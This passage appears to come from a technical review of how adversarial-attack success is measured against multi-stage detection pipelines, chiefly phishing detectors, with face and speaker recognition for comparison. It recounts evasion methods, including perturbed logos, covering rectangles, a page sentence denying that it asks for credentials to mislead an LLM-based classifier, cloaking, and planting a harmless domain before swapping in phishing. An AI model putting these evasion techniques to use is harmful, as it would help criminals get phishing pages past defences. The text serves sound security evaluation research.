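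For comparison, Singh and colleagues made perturbations for one component at a time. These always fooled the component they targeted but fooled the other less than half the time. The team put their overall success below 50 per cent because it counted only attacks that fooled both components. For impersonation, the gap between component and end-to-end success is real, because a face that the detector misses never reaches the matcher. The figure is misleading for a surveillance system without a missing-face alarm, because fooling either component is enough there, so a perturbation that always fools the matcher always succeeds.

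Singh and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. They used five photographs of each person and repeated each attack three times, with one detector and one matcher. They added the glasses digitally, so the results don't show whether printed frames would work in front of a camera.

### Speech filters and human listeners

Audio equipment usually removes the highest frequencies when it converts sound to digital form, which can also remove a perturbation. One attack confines its changes to the range between 7 and 8 kilohertz, where human hearing is less sensitive. In 2021, Travers and colleagues adapted this attack to a speaker-identification system and tried it on 150 recordings. Without a filter, the system identified 31.3 per cent of the altered recordings correctly. A filter that cut off frequencies above 7 kilohertz raised this to 79.3 per cent, and one set at 6.5 kilohertz to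 92 per cent.

This was not an adaptive attack. An attacker who expected the filter could use lower frequencies, but listeners would be more likely to hear the changes.

The team also studied how much an attacker needs to know about the intermediate stages. When their white-box attack on the model and the earlier stages had lowered accuracy to 40 per cent, it had changed the spectrogram half as much as an ordinary attack, but the recording itself about 25 per cent more.

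For an attacker without that knowledge, the team prepared perturbations on a substitute, a single neural network that performs the whole task. These could still lower the target's accuracy from 93 per cent to zero, but they had to be ten to a hundred times as large as white-box perturbations. When the team tried to reduce the traces at the substitute's inner layers, the changes to the target's spectrogram increased. The substitute could produce similar outputs to the target while processing the sound differently, so it was a poor predictor of what a check at an intermediate stage would find.

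Travers and colleagues also treated people as part of the defence, since a bank's staff may listen to a suspicious recording. They gave 119 online participants a short training session and asked them to rate recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants rated an attack that hides a command in a song as abnormal 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for genuine but noisy recordings. Such an attack may fool the model, but someone checking a telephone banking call would be unlikely to expect a song.

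The white-box attacks counted as successful when the system named *any* wrong speaker. At a bank that verifies customers by voice, such an error would often mean rejecting a genuine customer. A thief needs the system to mistake him for one particular customer, which is harder to achieve.

### Detectors that use language models

PhishLLM, a 2024 phishing detector that works without a fixed brand list, was tested mostly against attacks on one component at a time. To attack brand recognition, the researchers wrote the phishing site's own domain into the logo and counted how many pages the model still linked to the real brand. To attack the step that recognises login pages, they added a sentence to the page denying that it asked for credentials. To attack the component that looks for a route to the login form, they perturbed the page's buttons and links and measured whether the component still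 ranked the right button or link near the top.

The PhishLLM developers measured recall for the complete system in only one test, in which they replaced the text of clickable elements in the HTML code with images. PhishLLM reads pages visually, so they expected it to cope with this change. A good result would therefore provide little evidence about the attacks on its language-model components.

The attack on brand recognition also shows why a component's wrong answer matters more in some systems than in others. PhishIntention's domain check still catches a page matched to the wrong listed brand, but PhishLLM's model can output a domain that is on no list. If the altered logo makes it output the attacker's own domain, a check for a mismatch between brand and domain does not flag the page.

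Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, measured verdicts on whole pages. They gave six models the address, screenshot and HTML code of 19,131 phishing pages and 243 benign ones. GPT-4.1 had the highest recall at 93.9 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 90.5 per cent, while PhishIntention reached 27.9 per cent. Ji and Kim did not attack the detectors, so these figures do not show how the models would compare under attack.

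Even without an attack, a model that identified brands well could still miss phishing pages. Qwen, an openly available model, identified the imitated brand on up to 92 per cent of pages but labelled only 65.2 per cent as phishing. It answered "uncertain" on 29.6 per cent, which accounts for most of the difference. Treating every uncertain page as phishing would raise Qwen's recall to 94.8 per cent but would also raise false alarms on benign pages from 1.2 to 32.1 per cent. An attacker who can only make the model uncertain may therefore succeed or fail depending on how the system handles that answer.

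Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on fact-checking pipelines in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. They reported evasion rates of 20 to 40 per cent for rewrites tested against whole modern pipelines, and at most 3.9 per cent for word-level changes prepared on substitute models. They call the comparison asymmetric because the two methods had different access to the target.

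### What counts as harm

In the driving and face experiments, attacks designed for the whole system usually did better than attacks designed for one component. But in the phishing experiments, the joint attack on two components got fewer pages through than the attack on the object detector alone. Considering the whole system helps an attacker mainly because he can better choose where to attack, and sometimes the best choice is a single component.

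Later stages also differ in whether they can correct earlier errors. In PhishIntention, the object detector's failure carries through to the later components, whereas a car's tracker can compensate for a missed sign with detections from other frames. An attack on a car has to sustain the error over many frames, while a phishing page needs only one wrong verdict.

Researchers differ most in what they count as harm. In the stop-sign experiments, harm meant crossing a line, whether or not another vehicle was near. In the T-shirt experiments, it meant a collision, which is much closer to an injury. When a phishing page gets past the detector, the victim still has to believe it and type in a password. A face recognition system can fail to recognise a wanted person or admit an impostor, and these errors harm different people.

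A 10 per cent end-to-end success rate means different things in different fields. If an altered stop sign makes one car in ten drive through a busy junction without stopping, many cars may do so in a single day. If one phishing page in ten gets past a detector, the harm depends on how many people open that page and enter their details.

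## How errors of earlier stages are counted

In the test of their most effective attack, Roh and colleagues got 4,826 of 5,000 phishing pages past DynaPhish, but 1,188 of the 5,000 had already passed unaltered. A malicious input that the pipeline misses even without an attack is a *clean miss*, and one that it detects without the attack but misses with it is a *flipped detection*. Published success rates often combine the two, in proportions that depend on how the tester handles errors by earlier stages.

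When an object detector misses a logo because the logo is small or oddly placed, the failure is part of the pipeline's ordinary error rate, but when a perturbation hides the logo, the attack caused the failure. A tester needs to count both kinds of failure to know how many pages reach users, and to count them separately to know how many got through because of the attack.

### Three ways to test a later stage

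The simplest design gives the component correct inputs, as Lee and colleagues did with stored logo images in 2023. Such a test measures how easily an attack fools the component itself. A developer can use it to choose between two matchers, but it leaves out the imprecise crops and overlooked logos that occur in use.

A tester can also run the earlier stages, keep only the pages they handled correctly, and measure how often the component fails on those pages. These inputs are more realistic, but the selection removes the pages that were hardest for the earlier stages, and those pages may be unusual in ways that would also affect the component.

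If the tester makes this selection before applying the perturbation, the attack may still break an earlier stage on some of the selected pages. Selecting afterwards excludes every page on which the attack did so. After the attack that removes objects, the object detector still found something in only 40 of 901 screenshots. Testing the later components on those 40 alone would hide nearly all of the attack's effect.

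The remaining design sends every page through the real stages, so their errors affect the verdict. It measures how many malicious pages reach users, which is what matters most to them. That number includes malicious pages that the pipeline would miss even without the attack, so the tester also has to run the same pages without it.

Roh and colleagues used more than one of these designs, sometimes for the same component. When they removed all objects from 10,000 pages, they used only pages that the credential-page classifier recognised without the attack, so all 9,975 misses were pages it had previously detected. Their main test of that classifier included 29,496 pages, 122 of which it missed even without an attack. Excluding those 122 could lower the success rate from 84.1 to 84.0 per cent, so whether such pages are counted hardly matters for a component that rarely fails without an attack.

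### Pages on which no logo was found

The choice matters more for the logo matcher. Its published success rate of 87.9 per cent excludes the object detector's 640 clean misses (pages on which it found no logo) but includes the matcher's own 3,103 clean misses.

The team also reported that the attack lowered recall from 0.87 to 0.12, but the 0.87 was measured on all 29,496 pages and the 0.12 only on the 28,856 with a detected logo. On those 28,856 pages, recall without the attack was 0.89.

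In the test that covered part of the logo with a white rectangle, the team dropped 37 of 2,000 pages for the same reason. They used the same 2,000 pages for the joint attack. Without an attack, the pipeline detected 1,554 pages in both the full and the reduced set, so it missed all 37 dropped pages.

The tester cannot cover a logo that the detector has not located, so dropping pages where this happens is reasonable if the aim is to measure the rectangle's effect. But a user could still have opened those pages. Counting them as passed raises the success rate of the most effective rectangle from 51.9 to 52.8 per cent.

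### One count, two percentages

The 25,370 altered logos that matched no brand are 87.9 per cent of the logos in the main test, but 98.5 per cent of the logos in the blurring test before any blurring.

| Altered logos | Main test | Blurring test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 28,856 | 25,753 | 3,103 |
| Matched no brand | 25,370 | 25,370 | 0 |
| Matched a brand | 3,486 | 383 | 3,103 |

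The two columns fit together only if the matcher recognised, under attack, all 3,103 logos it had missed without one. The reason for this pattern cannot be determined from the published counts, so the attack's effect on the matcher is uncertain. If the matcher recognised all 3,103, the attack flipped 98.5 per cent of its 25,753 original detections. If it recognised none of them, all 3,486 remaining matches were logos it had also recognised before, and the attack flipped the other 22,267 detections, or 86.5 per cent.

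### The minimum share of flipped detections

The same reasoning gives a minimum for any attack. Let D₀ be the number of pages the pipeline detects without the attack, and D₁ the number it detects with it, on the same pages. The share of detections that the attack flipped is at least

(D₀ − D₁) / D₀

This is a minimum because D₀ − D₁ is a net loss. An attack may also make the pipeline detect pages it had missed. If there are R such pages, the number of flipped detections is D₀ − D₁ + R. In the joint attack, detections fell from 1,554 to 654, a net loss of 900. If the attack had also made the pipeline detect 50 pages it had missed, the pipeline would have lost 950 of its original detections.

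The table applies the formula to all the published pipeline attacks. For object removal, it uses the more realistic version of the test. The sizes of the white rectangles are relative to the logo.

| Attack | Detected without attack | Detected with attack | Passed as benign | Flipped, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing all objects | 3,812 | 174 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| Matcher and classifier together | 1,554 | 654 | 67.3% | 57.9% |
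| Rectangle, half width, full height | 1,554 | 945 | 51.9% | 39.2% |
| Rectangle, third of width, full height | 1,554 | 1,341 | 31.7% | 13.7% |
| Rectangle, full width, half height | 1,554 | 1,448 | 26.2% | 6.8% |
| Rectangle, half width, half height | 1,554 | 1,498 | 23.7% | 3.6% |
| Rectangle, full width, third of height | 1,554 | 1,500 | 23.6% | 3.5% |
| Rectangle, third of width, half height | 1,554 | 1,528 | 22.2% | 1.7% |
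| Rectangle, half width, third of height | 1,554 | 1,533 | 21.9% | 1.4% |

The two percentages are close for object removal, because almost every page passed, but far apart for the smallest rectangles. These had a success rate of 22.2 per cent, but the net loss was only 26 detections. Roh and colleagues give 29.2 per cent as the average success rate of this method, but 20.8 per cent of the pages passed without any rectangle.

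Tall rectangles let more pages through than wide ones of the same area. Roh and colleagues suggest that hiding parts of several letters confuses the detector more than hiding one letter completely. Their counts don't fit this explanation well, because a wide rectangle is more likely to hide parts of several letters, yet it was less effective. They also observed that icon-only logos were easier to disguise this way.

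The number of flipped detections also has an upper limit, because the attack cannot expose more pages than the pipeline had missed, or more than it detects under attack. The joint attack therefore flipped at least 57.9 per cent of detections and at most 86.6 per cent (1,346). A perturbation designed to evade detection would probably expose few pages, but the logo-matcher counts are a reason not to assume so.

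*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) identifies *monotonicity* as the assumption that would make the minimum exact. Monotonicity means that a cause never produces the opposite of its usual effect. Here, it means that the attack never exposes a page that would otherwise have passed. The fraction is then the share of detectable pages that are susceptible to the attack, which epidemiologists call the "relative difference". The work also notes that people who attribute outcomes to causes in this way rarely state their assumptions.

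Scientists who test insecticides have the same problem, because some insects die without any treatment. They use Abbott's formula, which *Compatibility of insecticides and a phagostimulant with Ganaspis kimorum*, a study of a parasitic wasp, writes as

(M_t − M_c) / (100 − M_c) × 100

M_t is the percentage of insects that died in the treated group, and M_c is the percentage that died in the untreated group. If we count missed pages instead of dead insects, the formula is algebraically identical to (D₀ − D₁)/D₀.

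*Insecticide resistance and behavioural adaptation*, a study of malaria mosquitoes in Burkina Faso, describes the World Health Organization guidelines for deaths among untreated insects. A test needs no correction if fewer than 5 per cent of them die, should be corrected with Abbott's formula if 5 to 20 per cent die, and should be discarded if more than 20 per cent die. The clean-miss rates in the three phishing pipeline tests were 23.8, 22.3 and 20.8 per cent, so all three tests would be discarded under this rule.

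The rule should not be applied directly to phishing detection. Many deaths among untreated insects suggest that something is wrong with the experiment, whereas a high clean-miss rate may describe a detector accurately. Phishing researchers can also run the same stored page through the pipeline with and without the attack, whereas a mosquito that dies in one test cannot be used in another. Recording both verdicts for each page would give the exact number of flipped detections, with no need for a minimum or an assumption.

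### Two conventions for the success rate

Researchers who attack machine-learning models disagree about which inputs to count in the denominator of the attack success rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), which studies models that combine sound, images and text, does the same on the grounds that the model's ordinary errors would otherwise inflate the rate. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) counts all samples. Roh and colleagues also count all samples for their pipeline attacks, apart from the 37 pages they dropped.

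The argument for using only correctly classified inputs is clearest in a comparison of two detectors. Suppose one has a recall of 90 per cent and the other 50 per cent, and an attack flips half the detections of each. Then 55 per cent of pages get past the first detector and 75 per cent past the second, even though the attack was equally effective against both. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses the success rate instead of accuracy under attack because accuracy under attack depends as much on a model's ordinary performance as on its robustness.

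*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also avoids the uncertainty about exposed pages. It attacks only inputs that the model classified correctly, so no earlier error can turn into a correct answer, and the fall in correct answers equals the number of flips. Roh and colleagues also attacked pages that were already missed without an attack, so their totals give only a minimum for the number of flips.

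### How common clean misses are in practice

About a fifth of the pages in the tests by Roh and colleagues were clean misses. The share can be much higher on more recent phishing pages. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled 451,514 real phishing pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They ran six detectors on all of the pages and a seventh, DynaPhish, on a sample of 4,190, because its web searches are slow and expensive.

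Three of the detectors were not in the earlier experiments. PhishZoo looks for features of known logos in a screenshot. EMD compares whole screenshots by their colours and where those colours appear. Involution is a general image-recognition network that the team adapted to compare logos. The table gives results with the original reference lists.

| Detector | Detected, all pages | Detected, listed brands only | False alarms on 2,500 benign pages |
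|---|---|---|---|
| PhishZoo | 78.3% | 77.2% | 93.9% |
| Involution | 64.0% | 81.3% | 4.0% |
| Phishpedia | 61.0% | 74.5% | 16.2% |
| PhishIntention | 52.2% | 65.6% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.1% | 39.1% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 29.5% | 30.6% | 26.4% |
| DynaPhish (sample only) | 22.0% | – | 0% |

PhishZoo's high detection rate means little because it also flagged nearly every benign page. PhishIntention raised no false alarms but missed almost half of the phishing pages. Ji and colleagues report that overall performance fell by 20.7 per cent compared with results on the detectors' original, curated datasets.

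These rates do not measure the share of phishing pages that would be detected among those users encounter. The team grouped similar screenshots and kept at most 1,000 from each group, so common designs count for less than they do on the web. The DynaPhish sample gives rare designs even more weight because it has only one page from each group. On that sample, PhishIntention detected 49.1 per cent, more than twice as many as DynaPhish, although DynaPhish is supposed to add to what PhishIntention catches. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a filter that reacts to certain words in search result titles and that affected 44 per cent of the sample.

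About half of the 215,676 phishing pages that PhishIntention missed imitated brands outside its reference list. To explain the rest, Ji and colleagues examined 1,000 missed pages per detector, all imitating listed brands. The counts for the two detectors most closely related to DynaPhish follow.

| Reason for the miss | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the credential-page or logo-proportion check | 349 | 39 |
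| Logo version not on the reference list | 154 | 194 |
| Object detector marked the wrong area | 68 | 19 |
| No logo on the page | 44 | 88 |
| Logo located and checks passed, but still no detection | 28 | 206 |
| Other changes to the logo or page | 357 | 454 |

In the second-to-last row, most logos had similarity scores between 0.6 and 0.83, the threshold Ji and colleagues used for both detectors. Only 28 of PhishIntention's misses were of this kind, so a more sensitive matcher would recover few of its misses. Many more pages failed the other checks, presumably most often the credential-page check, which Phishpedia does not have.

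A clean miss can occur even if every component gives the right answer. In the sample of 4,190 pages, 2,155 had no login form, and some phishing pages ask the victim to scan a QR code instead. A credential-page classifier that finds no form on such a page is correct, so retraining it would not prevent the miss. The miss comes from PhishIntention's rule, which turns the correct answer into a wrong verdict unless a linked page reveals the phishing.

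Some clean misses may also be the work of attackers. Ji and colleagues found real phishing logos that looked authentic but differed in small areas that seemed to matter to the detector, which they took as a possible sign of deliberate manipulation. In a laboratory test "without an attack", the tester has not altered the page, but the criminal who made it may already have done so.

### Should a clean miss count for the attacker?

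For a bank that wants to know how many fake login pages its customers might see, the right figure is the share of all malicious pages that get past the pipeline, including those on which the object detector found no logo. A customer who types a password into a fake page loses it whether or not the page carried a perturbation.

Pages that the pipeline misses without an attack should not count as successes if the aim is to measure what the attack accomplished. DynaPhish detected only 22.0 per cent of the pages Ji and colleagues sampled. If the joint attack flipped exactly its minimum of 57.9 per cent of detections, both in its original test and on those pages, its success rate with the earlier misses included would rise from 67.3 to 90.7 per cent, though the attack would be no more effective.

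Ji and colleagues' robustness tests show how large this difference can be. They saved pages from 110 brands and gave them misspelt versions of the genuine addresses, which produced 1,321 combinations. With unaltered logos, 76.1 per cent of these passed PhishIntention. When one attack altered the logos with a noise generator of the type that Lee and colleagues had developed, 79.9 per cent passed. Detections fell only from 316 to 266, so the attack prevented at least 15.8 per cent of the original detections.

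Hao and colleagues tested similar noise on PhishIntention after removing every logo that the detector failed to recognise unaltered, and only 5.5 per cent of their pages got past it. Most of the gap between this and the other study's 79.9 per cent comes from such logos, which the other team kept, although the studies also used different brands, pages and versions of the detector.

How earlier errors are counted can change which detector looks stronger. Against the same noise, Phishpedia let 47.3 per cent of pages through, compared with 79.9 per cent for PhishIntention. Yet Phishpedia's detections fell from 894 to 696, a loss of at least 22.1 per cent, while PhishIntention lost at least 15.8 per cent. If the noise caused few previously missed pages to be detected, Phishpedia protected more users in this test, but PhishIntention kept a larger share of its original detections.

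Separating the two kinds of failure also helps a developer decide what to repair. Ji and colleagues added 103 newer logo versions to a reference list of 3,064. This raised Phishpedia's detection rate on pages imitating listed brands from 74.5 to 88.0 per cent without adding any defence against perturbations.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting accuracy both on unaltered inputs and under attack, and notes that an error on an ordinary input may have different consequences from an error on one an attacker has chosen. In phishing, these two kinds of error are hard to separate because the attacker also chooses the unaltered phishing pages. An attacker who knows that his unaltered page already evades detection has no reason to add a perturbation that might make a victim suspicious.

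## Stages left out of a test and when an estimate is conservative

A tester can count errors correctly only for the stages they run. When Roh and colleagues attacked DynaPhish, they could not run two of the detector's steps because the phishing sites in their collection had gone offline. Each of these steps is an *unmodelled stage*, a part of the real system that the tester leaves out or replaces with an assumption. The team still called their result a "conservative estimate of evasion attack success". Whether it is conservative depends on what the missing stages would have done with the same pages.

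### What makes an estimate conservative

An estimate is conservative if its known simplifications all push it in the same stated direction, so that it serves as a bound. For an attack's success rate, the usual argument is that a better attacker could do at least as well. If a tester alters 100 pages and 67 get through, a better attacker could use the same 67 alterations and might find more that work. Similarly, Goodfellow (2018) states in *New CleverHans Feature* that the error rate under the attacks tried so far is a lower bound on the error rate under the worst possible attack.

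This covers only the attacker's skill. For the estimate to remain a lower bound, every other simplification must also make the attack look less successful than it really would be. The author also has to state which way the estimate errs, because researchers use "conservative" for different kinds of caution. Liu and colleagues use it for DynaPhish's test login, which reports a page only on strong evidence and so avoids false alarms but lets more phishing pages through. Hao and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know the detection threshold and therefore skips the 100 fonts most similar to the original.

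A valid lower bound can still be far below the true success rate. Researchers often test several attacks and report the highest success rate, but Goodfellow recommends counting an input as a success if *any* of the attacks works on it. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the inputs, the highest single rate is 10 per cent, while the combined rate is 100 per cent. Roh and colleagues tried their joint attack and their white rectangles on the same 2,000 pages, apart from the 37 without a detected logo. The joint attack got 1,346 pages through and the most effective rectangle got 1,018 through, so between 1,346 and 2,000 pages passed under at least one of the two. The team did not publish the combined count.

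### Which way a missing stage pushes

Suppose a tester runs part of a pipeline on a fixed set of altered phishing pages, and a share A of them passes as benign. The missing stage might catch a share c of the pages that passed. It might also release a share r of the pages that the tested part reported. The end-to-end success rate for these altered pages is then

S = A(1 − c) + (1 − A)r

If the stage can only catch more pages, r is zero and S cannot exceed A, so the measured rate is an upper bound. If it can only release pages, c is zero and the measured rate is a lower bound. If it can do both, the tester needs limits on c and r, and gets an interval:

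A(1 − c_max) ≤ S ≤ A + (1 − A)r_max

For example, suppose 60 per cent of pages pass the test, and the missing stage would catch at most a quarter of those and release at most a tenth of the blocked pages. The true pass rate then lies between 45 and 64 per cent. Without limits on those two shares, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and the test gives no information about the complete pipeline.

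In the DynaPhish family of detectors, following links to a login page can only add detections. The credential-page classifier that PhishIntention added to Phishpedia's rule can only remove them, because it is an extra condition for an alarm. The search for unknown brands can do either. It normally helps detection by adding genuine logos to the reference list, but Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a harmless page on a new domain, waits months for search engines to index it, and swaps in a phishing page once DynaPhish trusts the domain. They expect the detector to catch the page anyway if it imitates a brand on the list. If the brand isn't on the list, the page might avoid the test login that DynaPhish would otherwise have run.

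If a tester replaces a stage with the assumption that it catches every page it receives, the real stage can do no better, so the attack's measured success rate is a lower bound. If he assumes that the stage catches nothing, the rate is an upper bound. A tester who has stored each component's output can apply the decision rule under both assumptions and report both rates without running another attack.

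These bounds hold for the altered pages in the test, but an attacker may have better ones. If the missing stage can only catch more pages, leaving it out makes the measured rate too high for the tested pages, while the limits of the attack method may make it too low for attackers in general. A rate with both errors is not a bound on what attackers can achieve against the complete system.

### A low estimate supports only one kind of claim

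A measured attack success rate that can only be too low is conservative evidence that a system is weak. If at least two thirds of phishing pages get past a detector, any correction would raise that share, so the criticism of the detector stands.

The same figure can overstate how safe a system is, because an attack success rate of "at least 5 per cent" is compatible with any true rate from 5 to 100 per cent. Only 5.5 per cent of the pages carrying the noise-altered logos from the 2023 study got past PhishIntention, but Hao and colleagues got an average of 63 per cent of their own altered logos past it.

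This mistake has been common in research on defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and circumvented seven of them. The attacks in the original papers had failed because they were unsuited to the defences.

A claim of safety needs an upper bound on the attacker's success. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) computed one for neural networks with a single hidden layer. For a given input, its certificate limits the damage any attack can do if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Later researchers extended certification to larger networks, for instance through randomised smoothing. Roh and colleagues mention such methods as a possible defence for phishing detectors but note that they would slow down page checks.

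Certificates also leave out attackers who exceed the certified limit on the size of changes. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) points out that real attackers do not have to stay within such a limit. A certificate for small changes in pixel values does not cover a logo in a different font.

Whether a robustness estimate is an upper or a lower bound also depends on which attacker the reader has in mind. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains this for tests in which a strong attacker knows the model's internals. The robustness measured in such a test is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, since a better attack may exist, and a conservative lower bound on robustness against weaker attackers.

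### What Roh and colleagues left out

The two missing steps are the search for a link to a login page and the test login with invented credentials. Both are part of DynaPhish's fallback for pages without a recognised brand.

Roh and colleagues left out the search because they did not have the HTML code of the linked pages. They assumed that the test login would "always be successful in any CRPs" (credential-requiring pages, or login pages). They call the result conservative because it does not count attacks that succeed through a failure of either step.

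The most natural reading is that the test login exposes every phishing page that the classifier recognises as a login page, but the real test login is much less reliable. Used alone, it detected 43 per cent of the working phishing sites that Liu and colleagues had collected, and only 17 per cent of the phishing pages in a hand-labelled sample of newly appearing web pages. Its alarms are accurate but it misses many pages, which they describe as "sound yet incomplete".

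The conditions for an alarm explain some of these misses. DynaPhish concludes that a page has accepted false credentials only if the page sends them over the network, moves on without asking for them again, and shows no warning that they are wrong. The test login also does not handle advanced *cloaking*, in which a site hides its phishing content from visitors that look like automated scanners.

If Roh and colleagues assumed a perfect test login, their measured attack success would be too low, because the real test login would miss pages that the assumed one catches. They would then be right to call the estimate conservative for this stage.

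### Checking the assumption against the published counts

However, the team's results do not fit a perfect test login. The classifier recognised 99.6 per cent of unaltered phishing pages as login pages, so the pipeline should have missed only about 20 of the 5,000 pages in the object-removal test and about 8 of the 2,000 in the joint test. It missed 1,188 pages in the first test and 446 in the second.

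The 37 pages without a detected logo provide another check. A page with no detected logo goes to the fallback stages, where a perfect test login should expose it if the classifier recognises the login form. In the full collection, 640 pages had no detected logo, and the classifier failed to recognise only 122 pages in total. It must therefore have recognised at least 518 of the 640, or 81 per cent. If the 37 pages were typical, the pipeline should have detected about 30 or more of them, but it passed all 37 as benign.

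The white rectangles lead to the same conclusion. Covering a logo leaves the login form unchanged, and the object-removal tests showed that the classifier hardly depends on the logo. With a perfect test login, covering half the logo should therefore have let only a few per cent of pages through, but 1,018 of 1,963 passed in the experiment.

Other readings of the assumption lead to different results. In one passage, Roh and colleagues write that DynaPhish proceeds to the test login if the object detector finds no logo. If the test login runs only then, pages with an unmatched logo would escape it, but the 37 pages would not. "Successful" could also refer to the site's own check of the credentials. A phishing page that always rejected false credentials would behave like a genuine one, so the test login would never expose it. The team may also have counted only pages with both a recognised brand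 and a login form, and ignored any effect of the test login.

The table compares what these readings predict. The last prediction allows for phishing pages that contain no login form.

| Reading of the assumption | Expected recall without an attack | The 37 pages without a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Test login exposes every recognised login page | about 99.6% | Most detected |
| It does so only when the page has no detected logo | about 89% | Most detected |
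| It exposes nothing, and the classifier accepts 99.6% of pages | about 87% | All missed |
| It exposes nothing, and the classifier rejects pages without a login form | about 75% | All missed |
| Published results | 76% and 78% | All missed |

The fourth reading comes closest. PhishIntention's web page *Experiment dataset* lists 3,310 phishing pages without a login form from the Phishpedia collection, which Roh and colleagues also used. In that collection, 86.1 per cent of the pages request credentials directly, and the logo matcher recognised 87.3 per cent. If these two properties are independent, 75 per cent of pages have both. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds put the share between 73 and 86 per cent, a range that includes both published recall figures.

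This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and no source confirms it. It is also hard to reconcile with the classifier's accuracy of 95 per cent in the 2022 tests. If the collection contains 3,310 pages without a login form and the classifier rejected only 122 pages, it must have wrongly accepted at least 3,188 of those without a form. The classifier may have behaved differently in the component test and in the pipeline test, but the paper does not report the classifier's separate verdicts in the pipeline.

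Roh and colleagues also write that they ran the attacks on login pages, which would exclude the 3,310, but they describe their samples as random selections from the full collection. If they did exclude the 3,310, the fourth reading is wrong and the low recall remains unexplained. Searching for unknown brands would raise recall somewhat under any reading in which unmatched logos escape, but the paper does not make clear whether the pipeline tests included this search.

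### How much the answer changes

The measured attack success is too low under the first reading, because the real test login misses pages, and too high under the third and fourth, because it catches some. The published counts fit better with the readings in which the result is not conservative in the sense the team intended.

The joint attack got 1,346 of 2,000 pages through, a success rate of 67 per cent. The rough calculation below assumes that the real test login exposes 43 per cent of the recognised login pages it receives. If the experiment gave the test login no effect, and the classifier still recognised all 1,346 pages as login pages, the real system would catch about 579 of them, and the success rate would fall to 38 per cent. If instead a perfect test login accounted for all 654 detections, the real one would miss about 373 of those pages, and the success rate would rise to 86 per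 cent.

The low end of the range requires the extreme assumption that the joint attack never fooled the classifier, although that was one of its aims, and the high end requires the equally extreme one that the logo matcher detected nothing. The 43 per cent is the test login's rate over all the phishing sites, including any on which it never started, so its rate on recognised login pages may be higher. Even so, the published result does not rule out a true rate well below or well above 67 per cent.

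The assumption matters much less for the attack that removes all objects. That attack made the classifier miss 99.8 per cent of login pages, so the test login would have had almost nothing to examine. The 96.5 per cent success rate would hardly change whether the test login exposed every page it received or none.

For the white rectangles, by contrast, the test login could matter a lot, because the classifier still recognises the login form. If the experiment gave the test login no effect, a real one with a 43 per cent success rate could lower the best rectangle's result from 52 to about 30 per cent. The attack's own effect would shrink by less than this, because the test login would also catch some of the pages that passed without any rectangle.

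### A second chance to find the login page

Leaving out the search for a login page more clearly tends to overstate the attack's success. Roh and colleagues considered only that this step might fail and let a page through, but their test also gave it no chance to succeed. If the tested pages already show a login form, DynaPhish normally doesn't need to search for one. It starts searching when an attack has made the classifier miss the form.

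The search can send an input judged "benign" for further analysis, but it cannot cancel an alarm. Under the rule for missing stages, leaving the search out of the test therefore makes the attack's measured success an upper bound for the tested perturbations, although the team claimed the opposite.

It is uncertain how often the second chance would help. A link on a phishing page may lead to another login page, to the real company's site, or nowhere. If the attacker puts the perturbation on every page of his site, the classifier will probably fail on the next page too. In the 2021 field study of PhishIntention, about 7 per cent of detections came from following links, but no one in that study had aimed perturbations at the classifier.

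Roh and colleagues suggest that the attacker can make the perturbation disappear shortly after the page loads, to keep people from noticing it. This could make the second chance more useful to the defender, because the first screenshot would contain the perturbation but one taken after the detector has clicked on something might not. The attacker would have to guess how long the detector keeps taking screenshots.

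Testers can run the missing stages on the 6,344 phishing sites that Liu and colleagues restored. The sites run on a virtual machine, and the team released them with software that loads pages, takes screenshots and fills in forms. The team also modified the sites so that credentials no longer reach criminals. A tester could add perturbations to these sites and record how often the link-following and test-login stages catch a page that fooled the classifier. The sites would not have their original addresses, but the detector mainly needs addresses that do not belong to the imitated brand.

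### Other simplifications and their direction

A laboratory test differs from a criminal's campaign in more than the stages it leaves out. The table lists other differences that apply to the tests by Roh and colleagues. Some affect whether a page passes the detector, and others affect whether a page that passes does any harm.

| Simplification | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the models' internals | Too high for ordinary criminals | Less knowledge usually makes attacks less successful |
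| One attack method with a fixed number of steps | Too low | A better method may exist |
| No cloaking or redirection | Too low | A site can hide its content from the detector |
| Stored screenshots | Uncertain | A live browser may weaken the perturbation, but the attacker can adapt to it |
| Visible changes allowed | Harm too high | Some users will notice them |
| No blocklists or other filters | Harm too high | Another defence may stop the page |
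| No human users | Harm too high | Not everyone who sees the page believes it |

Some of these effects make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so the overall result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A reader can still use the table to decide which corrections matter for a particular question. Someone comparing two detectors can ignore how users behave if both let through similar pages, but someone estimating how many passwords are stolen has to account for it.

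The missing blocklists probably make little difference for new pages. In a 33-day field study in 2022, Liu and colleagues checked 99,000 new web pages. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many security scanners, found 36 real phishing pages, while PhishIntention with DynaPhish found 1,327. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which phishers who moved from site to site avoided more than 90 per cent of popular blocklists for over a month.

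Roh and colleagues defend the visible changes by arguing that phishing detectors run automatically, with little human involvement. That is a good reason to count a visibly altered page as having passed the detector, but it does not show that the page would deceive the person who receives the link.

### Do users notice the altered pages?

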